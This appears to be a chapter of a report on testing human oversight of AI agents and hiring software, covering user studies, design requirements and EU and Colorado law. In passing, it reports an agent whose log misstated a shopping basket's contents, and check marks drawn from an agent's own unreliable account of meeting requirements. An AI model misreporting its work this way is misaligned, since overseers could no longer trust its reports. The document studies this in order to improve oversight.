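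Other findings fit the argument less well. Participants in the coding study fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. People who regularly delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than those who didn't, although they should have been if delegating had gradually eroded their vigilance or skill. With 36 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had also added work before the run that simpler tools would not require, so some of their oversight had moved earlier rather than disappeared.

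The evidence shows that people often miss what current agents do wrong and often adopt the agents' preferences. It doesn't yet establish that the agents' design causes this or that oversight declines over months, because neither the coding study nor the Anthropic trial compared two agent designs, and each observed people for only one session.

An employer with enough recruiters could test the argument by randomly assigning them to two versions of the same agent. One version reports when it has finished, and the other pauses before every irreversible step and shows what it has excluded. For six months, the employer would plant occasional silent errors in runs on closed vacancies and, once a month, have the recruiters judge some applications without the agent. If recruiters come to detect fewer errors with the first version but not with the second, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right about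 the version that pauses. If detection falls equally with both, the pauses don't solve the problem, and the monthly results without the agent would indicate whether the recruiters have lost the skill or have only stopped looking.

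## From findings to design requirements for developers

The EduPanel experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors, but a developer can't tell from that figure what to build. Getting from a test result to a better product takes five steps:

1. Describe the failure: who missed what, in which task, and with what consequence.
2. Find its cause.
3. Choose a remedy that acts on that cause.
4. Write the remedy as a requirement, with a test that the product can fail.
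5. Build it and test it again with users.

### Finding the cause

The same failure can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it goes. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed but still didn't reach the right answer. A more prominent warning might have helped the three who missed the estimate, but not the three who had already spotted it.

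In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket contained only two. Training people to read the log more carefully would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

The preconditions for oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe suggest four causes to check, in this order:

| Cause | How to check | Remedy to try |
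|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | Give overseers the information and see whether they catch more errors | Display it |
| Overseers don't notice it | Ask them afterwards what was on the screen | Move it, or make them open it before they decide |
| They misread it | Ask them to explain it in their own words | Reword it, or show the evidence behind it |
| They can't act on it | Ask them to correct the error while someone watches | Repair the control, or give them more time or authority |

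A popular remedy may not fit the cause. Cognitive forcing, for example, can't help a recruiter who never sees the application.

### A constructed example: applicants below the top 20

This example and its numbers are invented. A provider's software ranks 400 applicants and rejects everyone below 20th place unless the recruiter intervenes. The recruiter's screen shows the top 20, and the other 380 are on a second page. In a trial, 20 recruiters each review one such ranking. In each ranking, the testers have planted ten qualified applicants whom the software ranked low because it didn't recognise their foreign degrees. The recruiters add only 10 of these 200 applicants (5 percent) to the shortlist.

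A good description of this failure is "Recruiters restore 5 percent of the qualified applicants whom the software rejected because of an unrecognised degree." The description "Recruiters rely too much on the ranking" would be poor because it assumes a cause.

To find the cause, the provider checks the log and finds that most recruiters never opened the second page. It then shows some of the rejected applications directly to other recruiters, who recognise 80 percent of the errors. Recruiters can therefore spot the mistake, but the screen doesn't show it to them.

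The obvious remedy is to make recruiters read everything, but at forty seconds per application, 380 applications would take more than four hours. A random sample of 30 would take 20 minutes but would contain, on average, fewer than one of the ten errors. The provider then discovers that the software records when it can't match a degree. This applies to about 20 rejected applicants per ranking, including eight of the ten planted errors. The provider writes this requirement:

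> Before a recruiter can approve a shortlist, the system shall display a review list. The list shall contain every rejected applicant whose degree the system could not match, and ten drawn at random from the other rejected applicants. For each applicant, the system shall show the passage of the application that states the degree. The recruiter shall be able to add any applicant on the list to the shortlist.

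In any one ranking, the software will rarely have made an error about any of the ten random applicants. But over 50 vacancies, recruiters will read 500 applications in which the software found no problem with the degree, and may discover a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

The provider can predict the result before building anything. If eight of the ten errors reach the list and recruiters recognise 80 percent of those, they should restore about 64 percent. The provider therefore sets this acceptance test:

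- **Technical part.** In 59 test rankings, the review list contains every applicant it should.
- **User part.** Forty recruiters who had no part in the design each review a ranking with ten new planted errors. A random half of them use the old screen. The product passes if recruiters with the review list restore more than half of the wrongly rejected applicants, with 95 percent confidence, and significantly more than recruiters with the old screen. They must also add no more than 10 percent of the correctly rejected applicants on the list, and take no more than 20 extra minutes per ranking.

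If the recruiters restore 130 of 200 applicants, or 65 percent, the confidence interval runs from about 56 to 74 percent, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same recruiter. That would be enough. Other results would show that the requirement had failed, and where:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only three of the ten errors reach the list | The rule for choosing applicants is too narrow | Change the rule |
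| The errors are on the list, but recruiters don't open those applications | The list is too long or looks unimportant | Shorten or redesign it |
| Recruiters open the applications but leave the rejections in place | They misread the information or don't feel free to act | Interview them |
| Recruiters restore most of the errors but also many correctly rejected applicants | The list has made them less strict, not better at spotting errors | Show better evidence for each case |
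| Recruiters with the old screen do just as well | Something else has changed since the first trial | Look for the cause again |

If the provider had instead written "The interface shall promote awareness of lower-ranked applicants", no result could have shown that the product failed.

### Asking overseers what they need

Overseers can suggest causes and remedies that a developer might not think of. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with three people each. Six participants came from computer science and six from psychology, and all had graded students' work. Each group met twice, for two hours each time.

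In the first session, participants oversaw an AI that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. They worked on paper with a sample solution and had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and some felt frustrated or useless. They thought other approaches would be better, such as checking students whom the AI had narrowly failed, or looking for the kinds of answers it was likely to grade badly.

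From the discussions, the researchers identified four needs: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with others. In the second session, each group built a paper mock-up of its ideal interface. The researchers then combined the results with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes five characteristics of good work. This produced twelve design considerations:

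| Characteristic of good work | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work; choice of how to work | Sorting and grouping the answers |
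| Relational | Contact with peers; with the people affected; with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for odd answers |
| Tolerable | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicts between roles | Asking the AI to regrade an answer instead of doing it oneself |

These considerations address motivation, which most tests of oversight ignore. But nobody tested the mock-ups, so the workshops don't show that any of these features helps people catch errors. Some features could make oversight worse. Two groups discussed checking the easiest answers first, and a filter for this might make the work more pleasant while leaving difficult errors uncorrected. The researchers warn that a human-like AI could bias the overseer.

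A developer can turn a consideration into a testable requirement. For example, some participants left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it tempted them to grade everything again. If they were right, overseers without the button should regrade fewer answers and catch at least as many errors, though a trial could easily show otherwise.

An earlier model for such sessions comes from news recommendation. Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, held four think-aloud sessions with 21 Dutch news readers. The researchers demonstrated a prototype news site on a large screen and asked whether people understood each control, felt in charge and would use it. They compared controls at three points in the process:

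- **Input.** Readers could see a summary of what they had read and use sliders to ask for more or less of a topic.
- **Process.** They could choose between six recommendation methods, including an "Explorer" for unfamiliar topics and a "Diplomat" for opposing views.
- **Output.** They could filter and reorder the finished list.

The readers valued the first two most. Many found the output filter confusing because it resembled the input sliders, and it gave them little sense of control. They also couldn't tell whether moving a slider would override their reading history. One reader suggested starting each slider at the position that matched the history, so that readers could adjust it from there. A developer could build this and test it by asking new users to predict what a slider will do.

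The sessions are weaker evidence of what people would do with these controls. The articles were placeholder text, and the researchers acknowledge that talking about a control differs from using it. Several readers liked choosing a method but expected to do so only when they had time, such as on a Saturday afternoon. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), by contrast, participants read real articles. One group could periodically see and edit the system's description of their interests, and a control group could not. Ten of the articles contained an instruction to respond in a particular way whatever the reader's views, which can reveal who is actually reading. A provider could hide a similar instruction in a few test applications.

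### Comparing designs

The fairest way to compare candidate designs is to test them on the same outputs with the same planted errors, and to include the existing design as a baseline. The developer can assign each participant one design at random, or have everyone use all the designs in varying order, with different cases for each. The developer should decide in advance which result matters most, and record errors caught, false alarms, time, confidence and preference separately, because a design can improve some of these and worsen others.

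After finding that people missed errors with Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to summarise the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a text with citations linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants judged finished answers with each design and then ranked the designs, where a lower number is better:

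| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer | Mean rank for preference | Mean rank for perceived help in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citations | 52% | 390 seconds | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Original Magentic-UI | not tested | not tested | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The specification may have scored highest because its tasks were easier, since each design had its own tasks. Luck may also have contributed. The percentages imply 23 judgements per design. With that few, if three designs all had a true rate of 50 percent, the best of them would score about 59 percent on average. The top-scoring design in a small comparison therefore needs a new test.

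The researchers ran one. They built the specification into the full interface, with links to the evidence, and had 12 new people judge four answers with it and four with a version of the original. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages also make it possible to work out where it came from:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
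| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, people caught as many errors as before. They were faster, but also more confident when they were wrong. If the developer had measured only speed, confidence and satisfaction, the interface would have looked like a clear success. With 12 participants, the trial can't rule out a moderate improvement, but it gives a provider no basis for claiming one.

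One likely reason preference and performance differ is that people don't know which errors they have missed. They judge an interface by how easy and thorough it feels, and a list of requirements with green check marks can make it feel as if the checking is already done. In this trial the marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent was wrong that it had met it. People also want things from an interface that have little to do with catching errors, such as variety or company.

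Preferences still matter because people may avoid or work around a tool they dislike. If two designs perform equally well, the developer should choose the one that overseers prefer. Workshops are also a good way to find out why a design failed. In the comparison of the three summaries, people who had accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that the flowchart drew their attention to the plan and away from mistakes in carrying it out.

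### What a developer can't build

Some causes lie outside the product. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant for a university statistics course over three months. The assistant had 2,493 conversations with 159 students, and the tutors reviewed a selection and commented on its behaviour. In week 9 the researchers made six changes based on earlier workshops and the tutors' feedback. The tutors liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with each other. But even after the changes, they didn't know whether their comments made a difference, because the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once.

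The tutors also gave the assistant contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. The researchers argue that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that someone with responsibility has to choose it. The study didn't measure error detection, so it can't show whether the changes improved it. It is better evidence about what remained difficult, since the tutors had several weeks to use the new features in their real jobs.

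Article 14(3) of the AI Act allows remedies both inside and outside the product. In the wording on the European Commission's page, those outside it must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Recital 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, likewise mentions both built-in constraints that the system can't override and the competence, training and authority of the people assigned to oversee it. According to an explainer by SAIG, Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. The provider can therefore pass on a finding about time or authority through those instructions, which the employer has to follow.

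In the constructed example, the review list works only if the employer does its part:

| What the provider builds | What the employer supplies | Instruction for use |
|---|---|---|
| A review list of about 30 applicants | Time | Allow 20 minutes per vacancy with 400 applicants. |
| A button that adds an applicant to the shortlist | Authority | Let recruiters use it without a manager's approval. |
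| A count of unfinished review lists | Staffing | For 60 such vacancies a week, plan 20 hours of recruiters' time. |
| The passage that states the degree | Competence | Assign recruiters who can assess foreign degrees, or name someone they can ask. |

The figures in the last column should come from the trial. If recruiters restore 65 percent of wrongly rejected applicants when given 20 minutes, 62 percent when given ten and 25 percent when given five, the provider can state ten minutes as the minimum but has no evidence that less time is enough. The provider can also test the instructions by giving them to an employer that had no part in the design and checking whether its recruiters get the time and authority described.

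A provider could also use instructions to shift blame for missed errors to employers. It could leave its screen unchanged and tell them to read all 400 applications, which few would do. Such a measure is hardly "appropriate" for the deployer when the provider could build a review list instead.

Writing down who supplies what helps, because each side may assume that the other is in control. In AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), participants played developers, users or the people affected by an AI system. Every group felt powerless and assumed that the others had more information and control, although all had received the same handouts. This was a role-play at a conference, but a provider and an employer could easily each assume that the other has tested a review list at full workload when neither has.

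### When a good requirement goes wrong

A requirement drawn from one setting may fail in another. The review list makes sense for 400 applicants, but an employer with 25 can read every application. The grading workshops involved no urgent decisions, so their findings may not apply to air traffic control. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, illustrates its guide to Article 14 with a smart insulin pump and a system that grants public aid, and warns readers not to treat the examples as specifications. An overseer can safely pause aid applications for an afternoon, but pausing the pump for that long could be dangerous because a patient may need insulin within the hour.

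A provider should keep the purpose of a requirement separate from the design that meets it. The purpose, that recruiters can find and restore wrongly rejected applicants, applies to most hiring software, but a specific design, such as a list of about 30 applicants, applies only under the conditions of the trial. The provider should state those conditions with the requirement, including the number of applicants, the time allowed and the recruiters' experience, and repeat the user test when a customer's conditions differ substantially.

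Prescribing a design in law or a technical standard can also keep providers from improving it. If a review list were required, a provider with a better idea would still have to build the list. A requirement that sets only the result, such as restoring more than half of wrongly rejected applicants, lets providers improve the design. But it also makes every provider run a user trial, which small companies may struggle to afford. A reasonable compromise is to publish a design that has passed a trial, let others copy it under the same conditions, and accept any alternative that does at least as well in a direct comparison.

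The hardest problem is that developers may optimise for the test. The review list in the example selects applicants with unmatched degrees because those are the errors the provider planted. Suppose recruiters with the list restore 65 percent of these applicants but only 5 percent of those the software rejected for a career gap. If both errors are equally common in real use, recruiters restore 35 percent overall, and the product still passes its test.

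Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the errors for the final test, keep them secret, and include mistakes the software has made on its own. Using new errors in each round would also stop the developer from tuning the product to old ones. The test still can't cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed. The ten random applicants on the review list can help catch those, but only if recruiters read their applications as carefully as the rest and report what they find.

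## Using test results to judge compliance

A provider that has tested its hiring software on recruiters still has to show that the result satisfies the law. Under the AI Act, the provider usually judges this first. A court or a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) may judge it later. Each has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Checklists and user tests

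A checklist takes few resources to apply, but oversight can pass it and still fail in practice. A user test shows whether people catch errors, but specialists have to run it. Langer and colleagues add that a checklist is never complete, because someone could always add another item, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift they may work. They also say that a single user test often isn't enough and that its results may not hold in another setting. General rules may therefore have to wait for meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

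In an invented example, 100 hiring products apply for approval. Human oversight works for 60 of them and fails for 40. Thirty of the 100 could do especially serious harm, and oversight works for 18 of those and fails for 12. A checklist costs €2,000 and passes 95 percent of the products with working oversight and 80 percent of the others. A user test costs €40,000 and passes 90 percent of the products with working oversight and 10 percent of the others.

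| Scheme | Failing products approved (of 40) | Of these, could do serious harm (of 12) | Working products refused (of 60) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist for all | 32 | 10 | 3 | €0.2 million |
| User test for all | 4 | 1 | 6 | €4.0 million |
| Checklist for all, then a user test for those that pass | 3 | 1 | 9 | €3.8 million |
| User test for the 30 that could do serious harm, checklist for the rest | 24 | 1 | 4 | €1.3 million |

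Screening products with the checklist first saves almost nothing here, because 89 of the 100 pass and go on to the expensive test. Giving the expensive test only to the products that could do the most harm costs a third as much as testing everything. This keeps out nearly all of the most dangerous failures, but it approves 23 failing products among the other 70. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliably someone can predict which products could do serious harm.

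### When to test again

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a product meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Roughly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. That covers a redesigned screen better than it covers a slow change in how recruiters work. A provider and its customers could agree on more specific triggers:

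| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The AI model, but not the screen | The technical tests, and a check for new kinds of error. If there are any, the user test as well |
| The screen, the alerts or the explanations | The user test |
| The recruiters, their caseload or their time limits | A user test under the employer's new conditions |
| Recruiters catch fewer planted errors than an agreed minimum | A search for the cause, then the user test |
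| Nothing that anyone has noticed | A smaller user test at a fixed interval |

The agreed minimum has to allow for chance variation. Suppose recruiters caught 65 percent of errors in the original trial, and the employer now plants 40 errors a month. If it investigates whenever recruiters catch 19 or fewer, it will raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of months while the true rate is still 65 percent. If the true rate falls to 40 percent, it has an 87 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first month. With only ten planted errors a month, no cutoff would do nearly as well at both avoiding false alarms and detecting the drop. "Mystery shopping", which the UK's data protection regulator suggests, could supply some of the test cases.

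### User tests that regulators already expect

A law can require evidence from users, as EU medicines law does. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the leaflet in a medicine packet must reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on the readability of labels and leaflets describes one way to do this, in which 20 participants, in two rounds of ten, answer questions with the leaflet in front of them. For each question, 90 percent of participants should find the information, and 90 percent of those should understand it. The guideline translates this into 16 out of 20 participants (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and the leaflet has to reach that mark on every question.

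The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers validate the finished design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants perform the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic conditions and after realistic training. The manufacturer's employees normally shouldn't take part.

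| | Medicine leaflet (EU guideline) | Medical device (FDA guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20, in two rounds of ten | At least 15 per user group |
| Task | Find and understand key information | Perform every critical task |
| Pass mark | 16 of 20 on each question | No fixed percentage. The manufacturer analyses the errors and justifies the remaining risk |

With a cutoff of 16 out of 20 people, a leaflet passage that only 70 percent of people understand still has a 24 percent chance of passing. A leaflet with 12 questions, each of which 90 percent of people can answer, has only about a 59 percent chance of passing all 12, assuming the results are independent. The FDA's approach avoids an arbitrary cutoff but gives the manufacturer and the regulator more to argue about. Its sample of 15 users is large enough to find common problems but too small to find rare ones reliably. A fault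 that affects one user in ten has a 79 percent chance of appearing at least once, while a fault that affects one in fifty has only a 26 percent chance.

A test of AI oversight could borrow from both the leaflet rule and the device guidance. The leaflet rule prevents a good average from hiding a serious weakness, so a provider could require overseers to catch a minimum share of each important type of error. The device guidance requires an explanation for failures, which a provider needs anyway to choose a remedy. It also treats user groups separately, so if recruiters and hiring managers both oversee the software, a test with 15 of each would need 30 participants.

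The numbers from these tests don't carry over to human oversight. A leaflet reader knows what to look for because the tester has just asked a question, whereas an overseer doesn't know whether an output is wrong. Leaflet tests also don't need to measure false alarms, and neither test follows people through months of correct outputs. Fifteen or 20 participants may be enough to find out why a screen confuses people, but measuring how often they catch errors usually takes more.

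### Where the evidence enters the AI Act

Some of the AI Act's general provisions already point towards such tests. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before placing them on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. The technical documentation must include test reports and an assessment of the human oversight measures. The Act doesn't explicitly require a trial with overseers, but a provider that has run one can include the results in this documentation. A report from a free online compliance checker can't replace those results, because it is based on the provider's own answers.

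The next step is the conformity assessment, which providers of hiring software carry out themselves, without a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to check products). A provider could therefore run a weak test, set a low threshold and declare that the product complies, and no outsider would have to look at the test before the product went on sale. Some biometric systems need a notified body, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already applies to those products.

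A provider unsure whether its evidence is sufficient can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of AI systems for a limited time. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use to support its conformity assessment. Authorities and notified bodies must take the report positively into account, but doing well in the sandbox does not amount to approval. For oversight, the main benefit would be that the provider and the authority could agree on the planted errors and the threshold before anyone sees the results.

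Providers of hiring software can also test it in real conditions outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, and the test may normally last up to six months, extendable once by the same length. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. These safeguards fit the earlier proposal to have a second recruiter decide any live application that carries a planted wrong score. The consent requirement may distort the results, since recruiters who agree to have their mistakes counted may be more careful than those who refuse.

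After the launch, the provider must run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Hit rates on planted errors, override logs and samples of accepted recommendations fit naturally into this monitoring. Much of this data belongs to the employers. The Act says deployers "may" provide data for this purpose, so a provider that wants to know how its customers' recruiters perform should write data sharing into the contract. It should also ask for the number of errors planted and the time recruiters had, because a hit rate is hard to interpret without them.

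### What the standards ask for

Many providers will look to a technical standard instead of designing their own test. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow one get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat their product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that its request for AI standards covers Articles 10 to 15 of the AI Act, which include human oversight.

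That standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, gives its publication date as 7 August 2026. Public comments closed on 7 October. A catalogue entry with the same title from CEN, a European standards organisation, shows that logging has its own part of the standard, which isn't harmonised yet either.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the oversight draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market. The summary doesn't mention evidence of how well overseers perform. "Requirements" could mean that a product must have an override control, or that its provider must show that people use the control correctly. A standard that requires only the control would give a presumption of conformity to products that pass a checklist.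 Reading the clauses requires buying the draft, which DIN sells from €105.20.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 is less likely to settle the matter. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as guidance for all types of organisation on controlling and monitoring AI systems, and a provider can follow guidance without having to demonstrate any particular result. On its own, an international standard also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The draft went out for comment in November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives the deadline as 16 February 2026.

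#### Who writes them

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, decides whether a standard sets a threshold for sufficient oversight. Setting one involves a value judgement that affects every job applicant, and leaving it out is also a choice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. When opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman noted that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised a public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but hasn't decided whether this extends to documents about how they were developed.

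The European Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers and advisers, but don't draft the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission will assess each finished standard before citing it, and afterwards the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. But the Commission had told the complainant that it didn't hold documents showing the experts' affiliations.

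The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission subjects standards to meaningful review. But it encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public. Publishing the minutes would let outsiders see whether the committee considered user tests and why it adopted or rejected them.

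### A duty to make people aware

Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias, is the hardest part of the oversight rule to enforce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that it requires the provider to enable awareness of this bias, which is a state of mind. They argue that a notice in the manual isn't enough if it changes nothing, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider might argue that the notice is enough regardless of its effect.

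Their reading requires showing whether automation bias occurred, which a single bad decision can't establish. A recruiter who accepted one wrong rejection may have trusted the software too much, or may have read the application carefully and made the same mistake. Seeing a pattern takes many decisions, and reconstructing the oversight process as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or look for suspiciously short review times.

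Judging compliance also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. For example, a provider might consider its software fair as long as the selection rate for each group is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If an employer has ten female and ten male applicants and the software selects three women and four men, the ratio is 75 percent and the software fails the provider's test. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100 percent. The overseer may reasonably conclude that such a small difference isn't unfair, and EU discrimination law doesn't oblige them to adopt the provider's formula. An authority would then struggle to show that the overseer accepted the output because of automation bias.

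Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the AI Act handles the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the interface, and the employer controls or influences most of the other causes. Yet only Article 14, which applies to providers, mentions automation bias, and it addresses awareness of the bias when a smaller caseload or a different screen might do more. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26 together with Article 14 and argue that employers should have a matching duty for the causes they control. That interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't state such a duty.

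They also see a gap before Article 14 applies. A provider can classify some systems in sensitive fields as not high-risk, for instance if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can give such a system more influence than the provider intended. The gap matters less for software that ranks applicants, because the Act always treats a system in these fields as high-risk if it profiles people.

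Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. The requirements could then improve without a new law, and providers would be discouraged from making recruiters suspicious of everything. But studies don't always agree. A provider that added cognitive forcing because of earlier studies might learn from the heart-sound trial that it doesn't always help. A standard would have to specify whose summary of the research counts and how quickly providers must respond to a new one.

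Proof is also easier to obtain before a product goes on sale than after a complaint. A provider can randomly give recruiters the software with or without a proposed warning and count the planted errors they accept. This shows whether the warning works, though not what any one recruiter was thinking. Since many employers use the same software, they can share the cost of one trial through the price. Proving that bias affected a particular decision at a particular employer remains difficult.

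### Colorado's presumption

Colorado puts the burden of proof on the employer. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law applies when a system "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026.

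Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output;
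- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the expertise to do it.

Evidence that the employer made a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output" also counts. (ADMT is the law's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology.)

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

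Coverage under New York City's Local Law 144 also depends on how much weight a score carries, but employers there decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In Colorado, an employer that says its recruiters use their own judgment has to produce evidence. Business groups objected to this. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for a narrower presumption closer to the statute, and for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

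The items on Colorado's list resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Authority is part of causal power, and information and expertise are part of epistemic access. But the items describe the review rather than its results, so a well-qualified manager with plenty of time could satisfy all four and still miss most wrong scores. Decisions that depart from the output are even weaker evidence, because an employer could produce them by having recruiters swap two names at random every week.

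An employer could measure the score's influence more directly by hiding the score for a random half of its vacancies and comparing the decisions, as the court in Dane County did with its risk score. None of the items Staney lists is such a comparison. The comparison would not settle the legal question of how large an influence must be to count as material.

Good evidence about the review helps to show that a high-risk system complies with Article 14 in the EU, whereas in Colorado it helps to show that the law's duties don't apply to the decision. Where they do apply, according to Staney, a rejected candidate must get an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has ten days to confirm it and 45 to complete it, without help from AI. An employer that interviews ten people out of 400 should therefore assess its evidence for them separately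 from its evidence for the 390 it rejected on their scores. Its interview records don't cover the 390, who most need the explanation.

In early December 2026 the rules were adopted but not yet final. Staney reports that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, that companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different, so an employer in both states can't assume that one set of records will satisfy both.

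### What a result proves in law

A poor result in a study doesn't by itself prove a breach of Article 14. Suppose recruiters catch 30 percent of the planted errors in a university's trial of a product. The provider could reply that the participants were students, hadn't read the instructions or faced unusually hard errors. It could also point out that the law requires a system that people *can* oversee effectively, but sets no minimum detection rate. An authority would have to show that the trial matched the intended use, that the design caused the failure and that a reasonable provider would have done better. A comparison with another design helps with the last two points. If similar recruiters catch 70 percent of the same errors with a competitor's product, with no more false alarms, the provider will find it hard to argue that people can't catch them.

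A provider's own poor result before launch is even less of a breach, because finding faults is the purpose of the test. The result counts against a provider that ignores it, because the Act requires providers to deal with the risks they identify. An authority that finds an unexplained failure in the test reports therefore has evidence about the provider's conduct as well as the product. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Because test reports can become evidence of a breach, providers have a reason not to test. Authorities could counter this by treating a missing test as worse than a failed test that the provider followed up.

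A good result supports only the claim that certain users can oversee the product in certain conditions. A trial that allowed 20 minutes per vacancy doesn't help an employer that allows five, even with the same software. The employer has its own duties under Article 26 and needs its own evidence about time, training and authority. It can rely on the provider's trial for evidence about the screen if its recruiters and caseload are similar to those in the trial, and then use a small number of planted cases to check that nothing has gone badly wrong.

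A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply and doesn't have to prove compliance from scratch, but an authority can still find that the product falls short. The Act expressly allows for the possibility that the standard is at fault. It also lets an authority demand action on a system that complies but still presents a risk. User tests could supply the evidence in both cases. Complying with Article 14 doesn't guarantee compliance with other laws. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision signed by a well-informed overseer can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if the system's output was decisive.

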